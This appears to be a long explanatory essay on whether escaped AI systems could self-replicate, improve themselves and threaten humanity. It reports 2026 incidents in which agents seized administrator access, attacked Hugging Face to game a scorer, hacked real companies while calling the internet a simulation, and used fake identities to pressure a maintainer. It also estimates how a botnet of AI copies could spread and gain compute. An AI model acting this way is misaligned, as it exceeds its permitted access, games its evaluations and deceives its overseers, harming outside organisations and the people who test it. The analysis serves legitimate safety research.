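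Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers even though Microsoft had released a fix the month before. Infected machines looked for instructions at a changing list of web addresses. A group of companies and researchers worked out the list in advance and registered or blocked the addresses, which prevented the worm's creators from using most of the infected machines. But this didn't remove the worm, and more than a million machines still carried it years later.

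Mirai spread in 2016 by trying factory-set passwords on routers, cameras and similar devices. Michael Bailey and his co-authors found that it infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. Early on, the number doubled roughly every 75 minutes. Its operators attacked Sony's PlayStation Network and overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Engadget reports that the attack on Dyn made Amazon, PayPal, Twitter and other sites unavailable to many users in the United States and Europe. In response, internet providers told customers that their devices were infected and restricted them to a short list of safe websites, which worked well.

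Kimwolf, a more recent botnet, is a closer comparison with Anthropic's experiments because it spread to more than two million devices, many of them cheap Android TV boxes. Several times in December 2025, defenders took down the addresses its operators used to control it. The operators then published new addresses through a blockchain, a public record that no single company can edit, so taking down an address became less useful.

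These cases give some support to both sides. People contained all of the older outbreaks. But Conficker reached millions of machines even though a patch already existed, and many owners never noticed the infection. A patch could also do less against an AI worm. CleverHans, the research group's own account of the Toronto worm, notes that WannaCry reached 150 countries in 2017 through a single flaw, so patching that flaw protected a machine from it completely. Against a worm that can look for other flaws, the same patch would make success less likely but might not prevent it.

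### How fast AI copies might spread

The most alarming projection comes from Palisade's public simulator, which uses the speeds and success rates Palisade measured in its replication experiments. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulator projected 13,000 copies within 12 hours for Claude Opus, which means doubling about every 53 minutes. The population would grow at roughly this rate if every copy tried to replicate every 45 minutes, 81% of the attempts succeeded, and no copy ever disappeared.

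Palisade presents the figure as an upper limit. The simulator assumes an endless supply of targets as weak as those in the experiments, and each would need powerful graphics processors. The Decoder reports that better defences would stop most real attempts immediately. If the population kept growing at the same speed for half a day after reaching 13,000 copies, it would need well over 100 million machines. The simulation is therefore useful for showing that copying time alone would not keep growth slow, but it gives very little indication of how large an outbreak would become.

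Anthropic expects much slower growth for small models on household devices. Freedom Bunker quotes the company's estimate of "a doubling time of days", and The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the early spread to slime mould or fruit flies. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that the population can grow only if each compromised device infects enough others.

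| Case | Approximate doubling time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade's simulator | 53 minutes | Unlimited weak targets and no losses |
| Mirai, at first | 75 minutes | Real devices with factory-set passwords |
| The Toronto worm, average over five days | 30 hours | A test network of 33 machines without defenders |
| Anthropic's estimate | Days | Small models on household devices |

Even slow doubling produces large numbers if it continues. At three days per doubling, one infected device would become about 1,000 in a month and a million in two. Defenders could stop this growth by removing about a fifth of the infected devices every day. That is far easier than halving a population every 53 minutes, but it would still be difficult when the devices belong to households that don't know about the infection.

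Household devices might also be poor hosts because people may unplug their televisions or turn off their routers before the model gets started. Anthropic estimates that even its smaller model would need more than a day to start on hardware as slow as the TV boxes. If an interruption forced the worm to begin again, many attempts would fail without anyone trying to stop them. A worm could avoid some of these failures by saving its progress or by running the model on a few better machines.

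Outside specialists disagree about how seriously to take the forecast. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because a system spread over many devices without a central service might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

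Her caution seems right, since a doubling time assumes that the population grows. Nobody has measured the loss fraction for AI copies on real networks, or how often they would find a machine they could use. If losses were larger than gains, the number of copies of the worm would never double.

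## Whether AI systems would try to spread

In most of the replication experiments, researchers told the agent to spread. This is a good way to measure whether an agent can copy itself, but it shows little about whether one would do so unprompted, as it would have to in an accidental escape.

An AI system might try to spread in order to survive or gain power, both of which Bostrom expected to be useful for almost any goal. It might also copy itself only because more copies would help it finish a task. In that case it could do just as much damage for a while, but it would have less reason to continue once the task was done.

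### Tests that give an agent a reason to copy itself

The best-known early test appears in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), by Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They gave each model a goal, often with an instruction to achieve it at all costs, and left a memo among the files saying that the developers were about to replace the model with one that had a different goal. Some models then copied what looked like their own weights to another server. The weights were fake, and the models were several generations older than today's.

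Boxuan Zhang and colleagues tested AI agents in a more ordinary setting in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025). The agents had realistic jobs, such as running a service as demand rose and fell, in which starting more copies was legitimate. The researchers measured how often the agents made too many copies and how many extra they made. Under operational pressure, more than half of the 21 models scored above 0.5, which the team treated as the safety limit, on its combined measure of risk. This is weak evidence of a drive to spread, because an agent could also make too many copies by misjudging how many the job required, just as human engineers often rent more servers than they need.

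Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, some of whom worked on the previous test, added a persistent threat of termination in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They were looking for what they call "survival-driven behaviors". But an agent under threat might copy itself only to finish its task, which is also why it might disable an off switch. A better test of a survival drive would be to threaten the agent after it had finished its task.

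Critics usually object that the researchers in all these tests set up the behaviour they were looking for. The researchers supplied a threat, a convenient way out and sometimes an order to stop at nothing, so a model might only have been continuing the story that the prompt suggested. This is a strong reason not to treat the results as estimates of how often models would behave this way in real use. It is a weaker reason to ignore them, because real users also give agents forceful instructions, and companies' files do contain plans to replace one model with another.

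Without the hints, a test can miss rare self-copying. If an agent never copies itself in 1,000 ordinary runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. A company that ran a million similar tasks might then see up to 3,000 cases.

### How good the laboratory evidence is

In their October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues checked the quality of this kind of evidence in 19 studies of eight properties that would contribute to loss of control. For each study, three of the researchers independently judged whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

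| Property | Verdict on the evidence |
|---|---|
| Agency, self-preservation, persuasion, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Weakly plausible, from few studies or narrow experiments |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible, with the most studies |
| Reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) | Weakly plausible, from two studies that agree |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative, from two studies that disagree |
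| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible |

They judged loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". This rating describes the evidence, not the probability, so it doesn't mean the risk is small. No study did well on whether its results would hold in the real world. Perhaps no study of the most dangerous properties ever could, because a responsible researcher won't release a system to see whether it spreads.

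The verdicts depend partly on how strict the judges were. More generous scoring could change the verdict on situational awareness from weakly implausible to weakly plausible. The verdicts were weak even though Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results.

The review's larger limitation is that it covers models only up to mid-2025. The Palisade and Toronto experiments have since provided much better evidence that agents can copy themselves, but not that they are inclined to. The most useful new evidence about their inclinations comes from what happened by accident in 2026.

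### How agents came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without being told to, which makes the incident more informative than a test built around a threat. Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August, OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR investigation, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

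The trouble began in training, two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent that needed a file it could not access left a note asking for it on an internal service that supplied software to OpenAI's agents. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents were also using the service to access the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around then.

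On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test that were using the message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service, and OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company switched to a clean copy, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents had been communicating on a significant scale.

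In the new runs, tens of thousands of agents worked on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret piece of text as proof of success. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

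Agents set up a new message board on 8 July, and within hours had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without carrying out the attack. They could have submitted these answers for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but over the next few days about 1,200 agents put enormous effort into trying to get past one.

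The agents organised themselves quite well. One with a large computing budget took over from the agent that had started the board, and it sent hundreds of assignments to others. Agents set up mailboxes and made rules for pausing or vetoing work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Coordination sometimes failed, as when an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead.

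The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, because the agents hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked. On 11 July one of them found a way to extract private data, and others soon got much further in. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual protections against hacking. OpenAI also sells that model to the public.

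The attack had mostly died down before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after an alert about a later run, and then stopped the test. By 25 July it believed it had shut down the research model and its derivatives, but on 29 July it found one more version from the same family still running.

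### What the July agents were after

METR had an AI model sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave several reasons. Of the 100, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited finding solutions or other agents' work, 66 showed a broader interest in shared computers or login details, and 21 mentioned helping their peers.

OpenAI and METR differ slightly on the agents' main aim. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks that learning how to fool the scorer mattered more. Adrien Carreira, who helped investigate the attack for Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. In all three accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test.

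How agents treated their own runs is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive. Some experiments on the board could crash the agent running them, and coordinators looked for volunteers. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to end its run to help the others, then reasoned that its chances were already poor and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." But ending a run doesn't affect the model's weights, so this doesn't show how an agent would respond to a threat to delete the model.

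Agents copied notes, tools and stolen data, but neither investigation describes an attempt to copy a model's weights. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator control of the software service. Removing every agent in the first group would not have prevented this, and no agent had to care about its own survival for it to happen.

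The evidence on power-seeking is less reassuring, because agents took control of computers and collected login details far beyond what any single task needed. They reasoned that more access might be useful to the group. Bostrom's argument predicts this kind of behaviour. However, the agents sought access to get a better score, and METR reports no plan that went beyond the test. METR did not investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

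Many agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. One concluded that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

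So many agents joined so quickly that the episode matters for the question of spread, because it suggests that an agent with no inclination of its own to attack Hugging Face could acquire one by reading the board. Likewise, a population of copies might need only a few members to start spreading, if the others tended to help with whatever their peers were doing.

These findings are less certain than their detail may suggest. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Agents had also faked tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

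OpenAI looked for the source of the behaviour in the research model's training. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Probing of this kind became more common during one training run. So OpenAI had unintentionally trained the model to try to break through obstacles.

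The inclination also depended heavily on the setting. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models tried to compromise computers outside their task over 100 times less often when run with the instructions and harness from its products. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but less so for an escaped system, which would run with whatever instructions and harness it or its releaser chose.

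### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests and, on 30 July, reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model little opportunity to do anything similar, so the scan doesn't provide a useful estimate of how often models do this when they have the opportunity.

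All four tests came from the same outside partner. In each, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine. But the internet was available because of a configuration mistake. The table follows Anthropic's account in its later assessment.

| Model | What it did | What it made of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept calling the internet a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real |
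| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

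Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. Some of the models tried to end the exercise, which an agent trying to survive would have little reason to do. The closest thing to spreading was the Mythos 5 package, which ran on those 15 systems without the model. Mythos 5 did try to use payment accounts and find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. Like the OpenAI agents, it sought resources to finish its task.

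In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated, but it has since changed its view. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident, with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

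A model with this habit could do great harm without seeking power, and its written reasoning would look innocent. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning.

In a replica of the situation, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the test doesn't show what they would do on real systems. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents over at least eight weeks.

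### The British tests

From 25 to 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with models from both companies. Unlike the Anthropic tests, these deliberately gave the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models with open internet access and without some safety filters to learn what they can do. On 28 July, staff noticed unusual data transfers out of their systems and ended the tests.

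In testing, AI models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. All the attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026).

In one case, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, describes how they created false identities online to pressure the project's maintainer. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents were trying to complete a hacking challenge, so here too they seem to have been motivated by the task. The published accounts give no sign that they tried to survive or copy themselves.

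The false identities are still worrying because these agents tried to manipulate a human stranger, whereas the July agents at OpenAI mostly tried to deceive an automated scorer. An escaped system would need skill at manipulating people to rent servers, open accounts or explain suspicious activity to anyone who noticed it.

### Warning shot or negligence

Some people see these incidents as a warning, because systems that are still controllable have shown what more capable ones might do. Others, including the security researcher Guerrero-Saade, see them as negligence.

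There is plenty of evidence of negligence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to act before the attack, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if its test environments had been isolated as intended. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had never explicitly told its agents what they must not do on the internet. The firm adds that some commentators wondered whether the companies' incidents were publicity stunts. That seems unlikely, because a police-style reconstruction made OpenAI look careless.

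But carelessness mainly explains how the agents could reach real systems, not why they attacked them. OpenAI's agents had clear instructions to use only the specified flaw, and many recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The two lessons are therefore compatible. The disagreement is about whether the same inclination would persist in competently engineered systems and lead to something worse in stronger ones.

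One way to test the negligence reading is to repeat the situation with tasks that agents can solve, clear limits and normal safeguards. If the bad behaviour disappeared, that would strongly support the reading. The hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured is some evidence for it, but even a small remaining rate of bad behaviour could matter over millions of runs.

It would also help to know how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated to find the "motives" behind them and the training that produced those motives. The behaviour would look like a fixable engineering fault if removing tasks that reward cheating made it steadily rarer, even as models became more capable. It would be a much more serious warning if stronger models became better at hiding it, or still showed it after developers had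 removed the obvious causes.

The most direct evidence about whether AI agents would try to spread would come from what they do after finishing a task. An agent that cared only about its score would have no further use for stolen access, whereas one that sought power would try to keep it. The July attack can't settle this, because most of the important agents stopped before they submitted an answer. Even a clear result would apply mainly to tasks that end. An agent told to keep a business profitable never finishes, so it always has some reason to stay running and gather resources, whether or not it cares about survival for its own sake.

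## Whether an escaped system could make itself more capable

An escaped system probably could not threaten everyone's life just by making more copies of itself. It would also have to become more capable than the people and AI systems trying to stop it, whose own tools would keep improving. People who expect that it could usually cite I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more capable machines. Whether such an explosion would happen depends on how much AI speeds up AI research and how much computing power an escaped system could get.

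### What the feedback loop needs

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a research process in which the improvements from one cycle help to produce the next. It doesn't require one program to rewrite its own code, and it can include AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. The process inside AI companies today includes all of these. An escaped system would no longer have the company's people, so it would have to run a more autonomous version.

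*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter standard. An AI system has to help produce a successor that can make a similar further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. These gains also have to continue from one successor to the next. A model can write a lot of useful code for its developers without meeting this standard.

Improving a model takes research skill, computing power, data and time. Somebody has to think of a promising change, write the code and test it by training trial models. Most ideas fail. The final training run needs suitable data and much more computing power than any one trial. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research computing on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A shortage of any of these inputs can hold up the rest,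 so a thousand brilliant researchers sharing one graphics processor would spend most of their time waiting for results.

### When returns compound and when they fade

More capable AI can find better algorithms, which in turn make AI more capable. But new algorithms become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ideas. Cunningham's team of economists modelled this loop using algorithmic efficiency, which rises as training a model to a given level takes less computing power. Judged by the cost of matching GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

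Let *E* be the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when efficiency rises by 1%, with the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed. It has two parts:

$$E=d+(r\times c)$$

Here *d* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, *c* is the percentage gain in capability from 1% more efficiency, and *r* is the percentage gain in discovery from 1% more capability. Progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips if *E* is above 1, and slows if it is below 1.

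Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If *E* is 0.8, each later doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. If *E* is 1.2, each takes 13% less time, and under the equation an unlimited number of doublings would take less than eight years, though in reality something else would run out and stop them first.

In this model, Good's intelligence explosion might not happen even if AI did all the research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

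*E* can also fall partway through. Suppose two processes each make up half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a growth spurt, and think AI's uneven abilities make spurts likely.

### The evidence from AI companies

To estimate how strong the loop is now, the economists measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They reasoned as follows:

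1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so a given percentage increase in effort has brought about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
2. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score.
3. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The actual productivity gain seems to have been about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, though the economists think this figure is probably too high. The economists spread the fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when the benefit was roughly zero, and Claude Opus 4.8.

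The answer is very sensitive to these inputs, as the table shows. The tenfold rate in the last row is another published estimate, which covers every stage of training.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| The economists' figures | 15% | 9% |
| Engineers became twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 19% over those points |
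| Algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |

In the last two rows, the loop would already sustain itself. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also think the gain per point has been rising. It therefore seems more likely than not that the loop was too weak to sustain itself in mid-2026, but this could change within the next few models.

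Anthropic's figures fit this reading. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites the company's report that AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. These findings are compatible because if agents did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require automating half the work.

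A METR test shows how quickly easy gains can run out. Contributors to a public contest had made a small language model train 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder reports that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the highly optimised program and budgets of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps to pick apples, and many observers say that agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit.

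The GovAI paper, published on 28 September, makes the strongest recent case for concern. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that fully automated research could add the equivalent of millions more because companies can run many copies of a model at once. Years of progress might then take months or less.

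According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the researchers calling for state control accept that limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Clark estimated in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that there was at least a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human involvement would exist by the end of 2028.

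All this concerns AI systems that a company supplies with chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic predicts that if AI could fully improve itself, the pace of progress would depend almost entirely on the available computing power. If so, an escaped system with all the research skill it needed might still improve slowly without enough computing power.

### How much a household botnet could compute

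Anthropic's October study of small AI models on household devices estimated that a botnet the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, according to volny.centrum.cz, and would have the combined computing power of at most about 40 H100s, Nvidia processors widely used for AI. The number of copies probably comes from dividing two million devices into groups of 15, the number of TV boxes Anthropic needed to run its larger model.

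An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If training a leading model takes 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the whole botnet would need

$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{40\times10^{15}}=1.25\times10^{10}\text{ seconds, or about 400 years.}$$

To finish in one year, it would need about 800 million such devices. If it also had to run its own experiments, in the proportion estimated for OpenAI in 2024, it would take 4,000 years instead of 400.

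Even this assumes that every device works at full speed and loses no time communicating. Hinton, in remarks reported by R&D World, explained that identical copies of a model pool what they learn from different data by averaging the changes to their weights. In a data centre, fast cables carry these changes. For a model with 9 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, one full set of changes is about 18 gigabytes, which a home connection uploading 10 megabits per second would take about four hours to send. Engineers have ways to send less data less often, but memory is also a limit, because the TV boxes had only 1 to 4 gigabytes each.

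Better algorithms might not help a small system much. Cunningham's team cites estimates that efficiency in the main stage of training has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. At those rates, after five years training would be about 98 times as efficient for the largest models and less than 8 times as efficient for small ones. In an extreme version of the economists' model, new algorithms give a developer no benefit until it has enough computing power to use them. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large models simply because companies kept buying more chips. A system short of chips would have good reason to look for other methods.

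Meanwhile, the companies would keep adding computing power. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate it grows about elevenfold in two years, so a botnet would have to grow just as fast to keep its share of the total.

The botnet would also be poorly suited to research. At the 0.39 tokens per second that Anthropic measured, each copy could write only about 34,000 tokens a day, and one difficult task might use all of them. Renting 40 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost about $1,900 a day. According to a chart reproduced by Willison, the median OpenAI researcher was spending about $600 a day on coding agents by late August, so the rental would cost roughly as much as three such researchers were spending.

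This calculation makes it very unlikely that household devices could train a leading model, but it doesn't rule out further training of a small one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Training a 9-billion-weight model on 10 billion more tokens would therefore take about 5.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. At 1% of its theoretical speed, the botnet would finish in about 16 days if it could solve the problems of memory and communication. Training on records of successful break-ins, for example, could make the model a better worm without making it much better at science or strategy.

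### Getting better without training

An escaped system could also improve without changing its weights, for example by passing on notes about setting up new hardware, as in Anthropic's test. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the success rate rose from 45% to 84% over five generations of notes. If nothing else changed, the same number of attempts would produce nearly twice as many working copies, which could turn a shrinking population into a growing one.

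But this kind of gain runs out quickly, since going from 84% to 100% would add less than a fifth to the number of successes. The notes also helped with a task that is easy to check, because a model either starts or doesn't. A note on which settings work for a particular chip saves later copies a lot of work, but it doesn't make the model better at inventing a new attack. The test did not show that better notes made later copies better at finding further improvements, which recursive self-improvement would require.

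Michael Bailey told Engadget that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to change its own behaviour the way some worms can, and that Anthropic had not attempted this. His standard seems too strict, because an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, notes and harness as well as its weights, and the Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code. Such changes could make an escaped system harder to recognise and better at tasks it can already do, but they are less likely to give it abilities that its model lacks even with a good harness.

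An escaped system could gain much more by switching to somebody else's model. When a company publishes a stronger open-weight model, the system could download it and give it the old model's notes and instructions. The company would already have done the training, so the 400-year calculation would not apply. In Palisade's experiments, a newer Qwen model copied itself more often than an older one with more than four times as many weights. An escaped system that switched to each new generation could become much more capable on the same hardware.

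Even so, the system would normally stay months behind the leading companies, and defenders could use the same public models. It would also stop improving this way if developers stopped publishing stronger models that its hardware could run. A new model might not share the old one's aims. If somebody released the system with written instructions to spread, a new model could follow them. But an unwanted aim that came from training would be in the old weights, and replacing them might remove it. By Bostrom's argument, a system pursuing that aim would then have a reason not to upgrade.

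An escaped system could use a company's best model without having the model's weights. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a replicator that steals people's login details for commercial AI services. With those logins, the replicator could use a far stronger model than a television could run, and perhaps have it improve the replicator's harness or plan attacks. But it would lose access to that model whenever the company closed the stolen account.

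### Getting into a data centre

An escaped system would gain the most computing power by getting access to a data centre. One break-in that gave it 1,000 H100s would provide 25 times as much computing power as the whole Kimwolf-sized botnet. That would be enough to run many copies of a large open-weight model and train it further, but far too little to train a leading model quickly, because a week's use would provide only about a thousandth of the necessary operations.

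Training a leading model in a year would take about 16,000 H100s working at full speed, and more in practice. At $2 an hour each, they would cost about $280 million. The system would have to earn or steal that much, or use other people's processors for a year without being noticed. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic's researchers saying a replicator might break into data centres "at a high pace" or cheat people out of computing credits. Either is possible in principle, but The Korea Times notes that Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

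People are also most likely to notice an escaped system in a data centre, because the owners pay a great deal for these processors and usually want them for something else. The system could lower this risk by taking a few processors from each of many careless owners, but training across scattered machines would again be slow. The system could do much better with a willing accomplice, such as a company or government that gave it computing power in the hope of controlling it.

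An escaped system good enough at hacking might instead steal the weights of a model that a company has just trained. A rogue superintelligence seems much more likely to come from such a theft, or from the escape of an already extremely capable model, than from a small system improving itself on household devices.

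## Whether it could kill everyone, and whether it could be stopped late

An escaped AI system could do enormous damage without coming close to killing everyone. It might shut down banks, ports and hospitals for weeks, and some people would die. In a much worse case, it might kill millions or billions. Extinction is more extreme still, because it requires leaving no survivors, or too few for the species to recover.

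A disaster that killed 99% of the about 8.2 billion people alive today would leave 82 million survivors. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If 4,000 were enough, a disaster would cause extinction only if it left fewer than about one person in two million alive.

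Public estimates of the danger often mix these outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is for a "catastrophic outcome", whereas Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is for everyone dying within a decade, so the two are not directly comparable. Geoffrey Hinton, who has himself given a figure of 10–20%, said that anybody who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

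### The routes RAND examined

In May 2025, Vermeer published RAND's study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

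They examined three threats that people commonly regard as existential. The table draws on Vermeer's article and on passages from the study that The Sociable quotes in *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Route | Main obstacle | The team's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Even the world's 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone or ruin all farmland, and the resulting winter would probably leave survivors | No plausible way to cause extinction |
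| Pathogens | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the system would have to find and kill them too | Could not tell whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out |
| Gases that heat the atmosphere | Somebody would have to make hundreds of megatons of them without being stopped | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear how AI would be instrumental |

Despite the nuclear result, it is still unsafe to put AI near nuclear weapons. The team considered three possibilities: a government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI system might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain control of the weapons itself. Any of these could kill an enormous number of people.

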